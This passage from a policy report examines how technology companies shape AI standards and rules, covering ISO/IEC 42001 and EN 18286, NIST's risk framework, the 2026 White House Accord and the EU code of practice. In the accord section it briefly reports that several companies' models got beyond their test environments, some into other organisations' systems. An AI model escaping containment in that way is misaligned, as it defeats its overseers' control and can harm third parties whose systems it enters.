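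The business plan lists the committee's officers by national body and omits their employers. Diab, the chair, is listed under the United States, but Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that Diab was a vice-president of the research arm of Huawei, a Chinese company. Marta Janczarski, who leads the working group on foundational standards, is listed under Ireland. The campaign group says that Janczarski worked for Microsoft, edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor on the same subject. It found employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia leading other groups. The plan therefore doesn't show whether an officer listed under Ireland is a public servant or works for an American multinational.

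Outsiders know even less about the other experts. ISO publishes no list of them and keeps the committee's working documents behind a login. The campaigners' sources said SC 42 was made up almost entirely of large technology companies. The best figures they could find for ISO as a whole came from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. That study predates SC 42, so it is weak evidence of the committee's makeup.

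ISO's page lists the European Trade Union Confederation, Consumers International and Small Business Standards as liaison organisations, which can contribute but not vote. Camille Dornier, formerly of the consumer organisation BEUC, told the campaigners that following ISO as well as JTC 21 would require a group to double its resources.

### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

ISO/IEC 42001, formally titled *Information technology* (2023), is a management-system standard that covers how an organisation runs itself, not what its products must do. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. The certificate shows customers that a company has a system for managing AI, but not that its hiring software treats applicants fairly.

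The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and a note adds that an effect can be "positive or negative". By this definition, both better-than-forecast sales and an injury caused by a product count as risks. An organisation using the standard also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

AI companies did not invent this definition. ISO gives all its management-system standards the same structure and core terms, so that a firm can run its quality, security and AI systems together. *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), quotes a nearly identical ISO definition. The definition makes sense for a board that has to consider gains as well as losses when deciding whether to launch a product.

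The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so risk in this sense is never positive. The Act's rules for high-risk systems protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft European standard on quality management, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), counts interference with a person's fundamental rights as harm, as well as injury. Under the draft, severity depends partly on how many people the harm affects, whether it can be remedied, and whether those people include children or others who are especially vulnerable.

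The Commission's description of ISO's concept as "organisational risk" slightly overstates the contrast with the EU's. ISO/IEC 42001 also has a clause on impact assessment, which covers a documented process for identifying and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. A company that followed the standard conscientiously would find out whom its system hurt, but it could still treat that harm as one consideration among several, because it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

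### An invented example

An employer that builds a tool to screen its own job applicants is a provider under the AI Act. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people apply to such an employer in one year and the tool wrongly rejects 200 who were qualified. The 2,000 applicants over 50 include 120 of those wrongly rejected. That is 6% of the older applicants, compared with 1% of the other 8,000.

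The tool saves €300,000 a year in recruiters' time. The employer expects one in a hundred wrongly rejected applicants to bring a claim, which would mean two claims at €20,000 each, or €40,000 in total. Having recruiters check borderline rejections would cost €90,000 and halve the errors.

| | Risk as an effect on the organisation | Risk as harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer assesses | Results that differ from its plans, good or bad | Likelihood and severity of harm to applicants |
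| The 200 wrong rejections | €40,000 in expected claims | 2% of all applicants, and 6% of those over 50 |
| The €300,000 saving | Can outweigh the claims | Does not reduce the risk |
| Checking borderline cases | Costs €90,000 and saves €20,000 in claims | Spares about 100 people a wrong rejection |

An employer that looked only at its own results could call the risk acceptable and skip the checks. A more careful employer might also count the damage to its reputation or the good staff it lost, and reach a different answer under the same definition. An employer that assessed harm would have to start with the applicants. It would see that older people were six times as likely to be wrongly rejected, which may be age discrimination, and it could not justify skipping the checks because lawsuits are cheaper.

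Neither definition settles whether 200 wrong rejections are too many. The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it sets no numerical limit. The employer has to weigh whatever the definition covers, and sets the threshold using its own judgement and any more detailed standard it follows.

### Why reuse was the default

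European drafters had strong reasons to start from ISO's text. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC let the European bodies adopt international standards or develop standards jointly. The agreements, as quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, give priority to international work provided that it meets "European legislative and market requirements". By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions from ISO and IEC. These figures cover every subject and do not measure how well adoption works for AI.

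Under its remit, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, JTC 21 is to consider adopting SC 42's standards and also to support EU legislation and values. According to ETUC, it had adopted at least six ISO/IEC texts on AI by June 2025, including guidance on risk management.

Reusing an international standard lets a company that sells in Europe and Japan follow one standard instead of two, and it avoids writing one from nothing, which takes years. In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's research centre, noted that the experts drafting standards for the Act could draw on ISO and IEC work for this reason. But reuse also suits companies that already follow the international text. If ISO/IEC 42001 had become the harmonised standard, a certified company could have gained the presumption of conformity with little extra work, while a competitor would have had to start from the beginning. Büthe and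 Mattli's theory predicts that companies with this kind of advantage will press for the text they already follow.

The anonymous expert who reported such pressure from American technology companies sat on both committees. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, partly supports the expert's account on the record. He told the campaigners that global companies wanted European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements. He did not name a company or confirm that companies had pushed for this particular text.

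### From ISO/IEC 42001 to EN 18286

Hallensleben objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act deals with products. The anonymous expert was more worried about the definition of risk, which would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". The expert said nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until members of JTC 21 read it alongside a law. The JTC 21 members eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line and change whatever did not fit.

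The two texts then moved along separate tracks:

- **May 2023:** the Commission requests standards for the AI Act, including one on quality management.
- **December 2023:** ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001.
- **October 2024:** the project for a separate European standard wins approval.
- **October 2025:** the draft, prEN 18286, goes to public enquiry.
- **March 2026:** CEN approves ISO/IEC 42001, unchanged, as an ordinary European standard.
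- **June 2026:** the formal vote on EN 18286 closes.
- **July 2026:** CEN and CENELEC announce the publication of EN 18286.
- **October 2026:** EN 18286 enters into force, according to Digital Policy Alert.

adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the October 2024 date, and CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the close of the vote. Seventeen months passed between the Commission's request and the approval of the project, which fits the campaigners' report that the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The dispute may not account for all of that time, because the JRC found that JTC 21 often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope.

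By September 2024 the committee had also declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC, a decision ETUC attributes to "the specificities of the European context". The committee had adopted ISO's general guidance on risk, but it departed from ISO on the subjects where the law's notion of harm mattered most.

The European Commission backed the experts who objected to ISO/IEC 42001. It told the Ombudsman that the standard and the AI Act had "foundational differences" in their concept of risk and in the overall purpose of the management systems they described. It therefore ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, the Commission's question-and-answer page on AI standards, uses the case to explain the Commission's general policy of preferring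 international standards but seeking new ones where the existing texts do not match the law.

The rejection was narrow, though, as CEN still adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026, which obliged national bodies from Austria to the United Kingdom to make it a national standard by September. Companies in Europe can follow it and advertise their certificates, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity with Article 17. A harmonised standard such as EN 18286 gives them that presumption once the Official Journal cites it. A buyer who sees both standards listed on a supplier's website could easily miss the difference. CEN-CENELEC presents EN 18286 as the clearer way to show compliance.

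### What survived from the first draft

The European draft, prEN 18286, keeps much of the structure of ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex matches the clauses of the two texts. The main parts without an ISO counterpart are a strategy for regulatory compliance and the clause on operation, which covers suppliers, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Several other clauses are marked in notes as modified versions of ISO's.

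ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to adopt a policy "appropriate to the purpose of the organization". The European draft drops that phrase and requires the policy to carry out the company's strategy for complying with the law. Both versions include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to improve continually. The European draft still covers organisational risk in a clause on the risk that the management system itself will fail, and a note warns readers not to confuse this with the risks that an AI system creates.

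This resemblance is weak evidence of any one company's influence. Much of the shared structure comes from ISO's template for management systems, which any editor of ISO/IEC 42001 would have had to use. Another annex matches the European draft with ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, in almost the same way. The first draft still mattered, because the Europeans had to argue for every departure from it.

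The European draft also describes how a company should consult people whose rights its system might affect, but only in an annex of guidance, so a company can skip the consultation and still conform. The anonymous expert blamed technology companies' lobbying for the scarcity of binding requirements in ISO/IEC texts. It is unclear from the draft whether lobbying had the same effect here, and the drafters may simply have doubted that an auditor could check whether a consultation was meaningful.

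### When authorities accept the industry's text

Authorities did adopt an ISO standard for cigarettes. In *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), Stella Bialous and Derek Yach studied internal tobacco industry documents and found that the companies worked through CORESTA, an industry research body, which supplied much of the science and proposed standards that ISO later adopted, including the methods for measuring tar and nicotine.

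The ISO method uses a machine that takes a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute. Many cigarettes have tiny holes in the filter that let in air and dilute the smoke. Smokers often cover the holes with their lips or fingers, and those who want more nicotine take bigger or more frequent puffs. The machine does neither, so a person could get far more tar from a cigarette than the machine measured. Manufacturers sold brands with low machine readings as "light". The EU relied on the same method when it limited cigarettes to 10 milligrams of tar from 2004. Bialous and Yach concluded that ISO's tobacco standards could not support any health claim and were inadequate to guide regulation.

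In both cases an industry was well placed to shape an international text before public authorities took an interest in it. The evidence is much stronger for tobacco, because researchers could read the companies' own files. Nobody has comparable documents from Microsoft or Huawei. ISO's definition of risk was in use long before the AI Act existed, and there is no sign that either company chose it to weaken the Act.

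Opponents of ISO/IEC 42001 could point to the AI Act's definition of risk. Commission officials followed the committee's work, and the Commission could refuse to cite a standard in the Official Journal. Policy did not shift towards the companies' preferred text, so the episode fails Carpenter's capture test. It is better evidence of attempted influence, which took up the committee's time and left ISO's structure in place but did not secure the legal benefit.

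A conflict between two written definitions is unusually easy to spot. Officials would find it harder to object if prEN 18228, the separate European standard on risk management, let an employer treat 200 wrong rejections as acceptable, because the AI Act contains no figure to compare with that number.

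## NIST's AI framework and the industry's part in it

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is the main American guidance on AI. Its idea of risk is much like the one that kept ISO/IEC 42001 out of EU law. The framework adapts ISO's definition of risk, although most of its text is about preventing harm, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A company that wanted different wording had to persuade NIST's staff, and NIST published the comments it received.

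### From mandate to final text

Congress ordered the framework in a defence act for 2021. It asked for "a voluntary risk management framework", according to *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*, a note by the law firm Wiley. When NIST (2021) asked the public for information that July, it promised a "consensus-driven, open, and collaborative process". The work then took 18 months.

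| Date | What NIST did | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Requested information | Reply by 15 September, after an extension |
| October 2021 | Held a three-day workshop | Take part |
| December 2021 | Published a concept paper | Comment and suggest topics |
| March 2022 | Published the first draft and held a second workshop, with a day on harmful bias | Take part, and comment by 29 April |
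| August 2022 | Published the second draft | Comment by late September |
| January 2023 | Published the final framework | – |

NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments on its drafts from more than 240 organisations, including technology companies, trade associations, universities and campaign groups. ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards work, had urged its stakeholders, many of them companies, to respond to NIST's first request.

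NIST's AI framework is voluntary and flexible, as business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce wanted. But Congress had made it voluntary before anyone commented, and NIST had already written a flexible framework for cybersecurity in 2014. The agency would probably have produced something similar if no company had commented.

Some academics, including Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, made a more specific request, urging NIST to include catastrophic risks in risk assessment. In the final text, NIST advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system where "catastrophic risks are present" until they can manage them. This advice is more likely than the framework's voluntary design to reflect outside influence, because Congress had not asked for the advice. Even so, NIST's staff may have had the idea already or heard it from several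 people.

Between the first draft and the final version, NIST also changed fairness from a guiding principle to one of the characteristics that an organisation should look for in a system. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists fairness alongside safety and security. A developer hoping for less scrutiny of bias probably would not have asked for this change, though a firm that sells bias audits might have.

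A researcher comparing the drafts with the comments would also need to check which other requests from the same organisations NIST had rejected. The comparison would still not cover what people told NIST's staff at workshops.

### The consortium and the Center

After President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the government set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST. In February 2024 it added a consortium of more than 200 organisations to help develop guidelines and tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all joined, along with universities and non-profits. Members worked in groups on subjects such as red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). This gave companies a more continuous role than submitting comments. It is also harder for outsiders to follow, because the groups did not work through a public comment file.

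The limits of that role became clear in 2025, when the new government rewrote the terms. In March *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the members a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. Companies may have welcomed some of these changes.

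The testing agreements continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the institute examine major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Center made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release and do related research. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the government renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI policy.

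A government tester who has used the model can check some of the company's claims, which social media researchers often could not do. But the companies take part voluntarily, so the Center has reason to avoid tests or publications that might lead a company to withdraw. It would be useful to know whether any developer has refused a test or objected to a finding.

### Who supplies the first text

In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to do the first drafting of standards itself, a stage that Büthe and Mattli consider very important. It collects ideas from anyone who wants to contribute, writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and offers it to a private standards body as a starting point. The early subjects were how to document AI models and datasets, and how to test AI systems.

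NIST's zero draft could weaken the advantage of companies with an internal policy ready to submit to a standards body. Contributors still need time and expertise, though, and a company could send its internal policy to NIST instead. If NIST published each contribution next to the zero draft, readers could see whose wording it had used. The standards body could still rewrite the text later in meetings closed to the public.

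Companies have a stronger starting position on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In February 2026 the Center launched an initiative on agent standards, partly to support standards led by industry. By then companies had already written the best-known protocols. Anthropic released one for connecting AI models to tools and data in 2024, and Google released one for communication between agents in 2025. Both companies later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Officials who want a standard that people will use can hardly ignore these protocols, which gives the two companies influence over the technical design. That influence does not make the design bad for the public, and open protocols can also help smaller firms.

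### The risks the White House wanted removed

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from the framework. The 2023 framework has a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and it recommends assessing the environmental impact of training a model. NIST covered misinformation more fully in a 2024 companion document on generative AI, under the heading "information integrity."

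Politics explains this instruction better than company lobbying does. The deletion would fit the companies' apparent priorities, since Strauss and colleagues found that the companies publish little on misinformation. But in his first days in office in January 2025, President Trump had signed orders ending federal diversity programmes and accusing the previous government of using misinformation as a pretext for censorship. Another order called for AI free from "ideological bias". The instruction applied those policies to NIST.

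Removing these subjects from the framework was also not a prominent demand in the proposals that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sent in March 2025, after the White House invited comments on the plan. The proposals concentrated on issues such as export controls, energy and government use of AI. The companies may still have asked privately, or another company may have asked in one of the more than 10,000 comments the government received. Searching the comments for the three subjects would be an easy way to check for requests from other companies.

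Companies had little to gain from asking for changes to the framework, because nobody has to follow it. The wording of NIST documents can matter more where a state law refers to them. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company can defend itself against some claims if it found the violation through its own review and substantially followed the latest version of the framework's generative AI companion. If NIST removed a risk from that document, a company could use the defence without addressing that risk.

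NIST has not finished the revision. In a notice on the online edition of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), it repeats the instruction and adds that "a revised version is in progress". Congress may also change the mandate. In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing to prepare for renewing the National AI Initiative Act, the part of the 2021 defence act that ordered the framework. The only witness listed in the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) was Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

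This case shows why the list of risks in a document is not enough to infer industry influence. An elected government openly decided which risks NIST should stop naming. Whether that decision was good is a separate question, and people harmed by a biased system lose the same protection regardless of who removed the reference.

### A rulebook that only some companies have seen

The government's later work on advanced models was much less open than NIST's framework. In July 2026 it was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing such models, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). On 4 August officials went through the resulting framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. The White House had no plans to publish it, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation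 framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. A company that knows how the government will judge a model can prepare for the test better than rivals that have to guess. There may be good reason to withhold some of the tests, since detailed tests for cyberattacks could help attackers, but that would not justify withholding the procedure. Secrecy also stops outsiders from making the comparison that NIST's published drafts and comments allow.

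### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

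1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the text at length. The accord leaves open whether Congress or regulators will later turn these steps into law.

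*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the government's AI task force and the six companies set on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and to aim to have its board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

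The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum standard shared by all the signatories or separate standards that each company writes for itself. In either case, the signatories would write the standards, and the published commitments do not require them to publish the standards or get approval from NIST, the Center or anyone else outside the companies. The companies also did not promise a public comment period like the ones NIST held for its framework.

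The external auditor is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. A company that planned to check its models for dangerous behaviour once a year, and did so, could pass. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness. The audits will be only as demanding as the standards that the companies write in January, unless the auditor is free to criticise those standards.

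The companies' influence over the accord is harder to judge. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it for his company, and he and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But Trump already opposed new AI safety rules, so the gift may not have changed anything. The companies also disagreed about how far the government should go. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

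The government was also under pressure to act because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got beyond test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. These incidents probably explain why the accord's examples include hacking, biosecurity and chemical threats but not bias or misinformation. The companies had long studied the dangers it names, the government cared about national security, and the incidents were in the news, so no single party need have set the agenda.

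The task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force has 120 days from its first meeting on 15 October, or until about 12 February 2027. The companies' minimum standards are due 12 days earlier, so officials considering what to require will probably have the companies' text before they finish their own.

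## Written submissions to consultations and the EU code of practice

The six companies that signed the White House Accord can write their safety standards without consulting the public. Most government work on AI leaves a fuller record, because replies to public consultations show what companies asked for in their own words. American researchers have begun to analyse thousands of these replies. In Europe, a code of practice for AI developers went through four versions, so readers can compare some requests with the text that followed.

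### What commenters cite

Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies will overwhelm an agency with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments on American AI policy. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each docket dealt mainly with AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The agencies had received 13,698 comments on these dockets.

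The team discarded about three-quarters of these, mostly from individuals, because they were under two pages long. They also removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664 comments. Companies sent 709, more than any other group. The main statistical model lists only 26 dockets, so some of the 40 probably contributed no comments to the analysis.

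The researchers marked the citations in about a hundred comments by hand, then used a Google language model to find citations in all the comments. In the hand-marked comments, about four in five of the citations the model returned were correct, and it missed between one in ten and one in five. The researchers then used rules and other AI tools to sort the commenters and sources into types. Of the 26,540 sources, more than half were websites and a fifth were research articles.

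Longer comments cite more sources, so the team estimated how many each type of commenter would cite in a comment of typical length. The model also adjusted for organisations that commented repeatedly and for differences between dockets.

| Commenter | Sources in a comment of typical length | Research articles, compared with companies | Own work as a share of research cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 times as many | 40% |
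| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 times as many | 14% |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times as many | 16% |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference | 2% |
| Companies | 4.0 | – | 16% |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times as many | – |

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms describe their own experience while their associations make the legal case. If so, the companies' figures understate how much evidence industry as a whole submits.

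The team also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work, including its web pages. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 56% did so at least once, but 38 produced 55% of the self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. The team had expected more self-citation from companies, based on research on public health consultations, but found no reliable difference.

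When companies cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, papers posted online before peer review. The figure was 49% for civil society groups and 39% for universities. The companies' figure is based on only 117 citations, and across all citations, not just those to their own research, the groups cited preprints about equally often. Posting papers before review is normal in AI, so the figure is a reason to read a company's paper carefully rather than a sign of misconduct. Tran and colleagues write that businesses most often refer to their own research, but by their own count universities do so far more.

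### Why few citations do not rule out information capture

Tran and colleagues conclude that information capture is unlikely to happen through public comments alone, because companies supply fewer sources than most other groups and no more of the formal literature. But they think companies have large advantages in the press, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress, and none of these appears in a docket.

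That is a fair conclusion about citations, but Wagner's theory is about volume, and holding length constant removes volume from the comparison, so the analysis tests only part of the theory. In the team's model, doubling the length of a comment multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a company that wrote twice as much as a university would cite about as many sources. The team also left out supplementary attachments, where a company would probably put its technical detail, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. A company can also make officials depend on facts that have no published source, such as its own test results, and a count of citations would miss these.

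The study takes its title from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguishes honest brokers, experts who widen the range of options before a decision-maker, from issue advocates, who argue for one option. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite every kind of source, and companies issue advocates because they rely on their own experience and on websites. These labels go beyond the evidence because the study did not record what any comment asked for, and a campaign group that cites thirty sources in support of a ban is still an advocate.

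### Whether comments change rules

Many of the AI dockets never led to a binding rule, so the evidence on whether comments matter comes from other subjects. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between proposal and final version. Agencies tended to move towards what businesses had asked for, but not towards what other commenters wanted. The effect was larger when businesses made up more of the commenters.

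That is evidence of influence, though other explanations are possible. An agency that expects objections may propose a stricter rule than it wants, then relax it as planned. Businesses may also ask for smaller and more workable changes than other commenters do.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. How often an agency mentions a company is therefore a poor measure of the company's influence.

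The two findings are compatible, because agencies could reject most of the comments they cite and still favour businesses when they do change the text. Neither method would detect a company that had persuaded officials before they published a proposal, because that company would then write in to support the draft and the text would stay the same.

### Two AI consultations

Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith (2024), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed replies to the European Commission's public consultations on AI rules. Every type of respondent expressed some concern about AI and supported some regulation. Businesses worried less than others and preferred laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with more competitive AI industries. This suggests that businesses in general don't want strict rules as a way to keep out competitors. A few of the largest developers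 still might, since most businesses that answer such consultations buy AI systems or sell modest ones. The study did not try to establish whose preferences influenced the final rules.

The White House's consultation on its AI Action Plan closed in March 2025 with more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI and Google asked the government to protect their ability to train models on copyrighted material and to stop states from making their own rules for advanced AI. The plan, published in July, left the copyright question open, but it directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. Anthropic had asked the government to test models for national security risks, and the plan assigned that testing to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

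These matches are weak evidence of influence, because the government might well have written the same plan without the companies' comments. In February 2025, weeks before the companies replied, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" the technology. The Center's predecessor had already agreed in 2024 to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Some of the opposition to the companies came from artists. Tran and colleagues reproduce two letters, apparently to this consultation, from an artist in the animation industry and the owner of a small business that serves the entertainment industry. Both complain, in almost identical words, that OpenAI and Google wanted "special carve outs in copyright law". The team removed such letters as duplicates, citing research showing that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. Removing them is reasonable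 in a study of citations, but it means the 2,664 comments don't measure how many people objected to a proposal.

### Four drafts of the EU code

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The AI Act's duties for providers of these models began in August 2025, before any harmonised standard covered them, so the EU arranged for a code of practice. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that do not sign have to convince the Commission in some other way. A model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train is presumed to have "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. Providers of such models must also assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

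The Commission appointed 13 independent experts in September 2024 to chair the drafting, and about 1,000 people took part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code came out on 10 July 2025.

Much of the dispute was about which risks every signatory would have to assess. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the first draft listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) merged automated research into loss of control and added a second, weaker list of risks "for consideration", which included threats to privacy.

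| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Mandatory | Optional | Not named, but signatories must consider fundamental rights |
| Privacy | Not among the six | For consideration | Optional | Signatories must consider fundamental rights |

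The third draft of the code made it optional for signatories to treat discrimination as a systemic risk. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025), an analysis for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, attributes this change to the second draft, but that draft lists "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that signatories commit to treating as systemic.

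By then, Google and Microsoft had both argued that discrimination should move to the optional list. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that they did so in identical wording in confidential papers to member states. The campaigners conclude that the two rivals coordinated their positions in detail, and it is hard to think of another explanation, unless both copied from a trade association.

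Civil society groups had asked for the opposite. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) wanted the first draft to define the risk of discrimination more broadly. It objected to "large-scale", because discrimination against a small minority might then get the lowest priority, and to "illegal", because it was not yet clear how discrimination law applied to these models. The second draft kept both words. CDT's published donors have included Google and Microsoft, so in this case company funding did not stop a group from opposing the companies' position.

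### Whether discrimination is a systemic risk

The chairs had a legal reason for the change that did not depend on lobbying. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Less advanced models can also discriminate, so on a strict reading discrimination is not specific to the most capable models, whereas helping someone make a nerve agent may be. The third draft added that other laws, including the Act's own rules for high-risk systems, deal better with risks such as discrimination.

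CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) answers both points. The Act's definition also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and its preamble gives harmful bias as an example of a risk from these models. A widely used model spreads its faults to every product built on it, so its scale matters as well as its abilities. CDT also cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against people who used it.

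The other laws also leave a gap. If a small firm builds hiring software on a large company's model, the firm must manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving users technical information. It may be unable to remove bias that comes from the underlying model, and the code would not require the model's provider to look for that bias. CDT points out that the EU's rules for online platforms cover only the largest services, and that its competition rules for digital gatekeepers require no assessment of fundamental rights.

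CDT makes the better case on the Act's overall purpose, but the wording of the definition partly supports the chairs. The gap matters most for people such as job applicants, who had no representative in the provider workshops.

Under the third draft, companies had to assess a risk from the optional list only if they themselves judged it reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Civil society participants warned in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that outside assessors would then examine only the risks that the company had identified.

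The final code partly reversed the change. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that signatories must list possible risks from broad types, including public health, safety and fundamental rights, and then determine which are systemic. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome this as the end of the two-level list. However, the code still names four risks that every signatory must assess regardless of its own analysis, and discrimination is not one of them. Both authors recommend adding it when the Commission reviews the code.

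Companies disagreed about which risks should be on the list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, comments from a company that hosts openly available models, objected to the mandatory risks from the first draft onwards and called for attention to "more immediate concerns". The four mandatory risks that remained are close to subjects that the largest laboratories already study, which is what industrial selection would produce. In the second draft, the chairs listed their criteria for choosing risks, and one was whether existing work by providers or scientists had shown that the risk could be assessed. Funding research on a risk makes it more likely to meet that criterion. But discrimination had met it in the second draft, so the criterion does not explain why the third draft moved that risk.

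### Copyright

Copyright provoked even more lobbying. A source at a non-profit told the campaigners that industry's resistance to outside testing was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Google and Microsoft complained that the second draft reversed the usual burden of proof by making them prove they had complied. Authors answered that they could not prove anything themselves because companies do not disclose which works they used.

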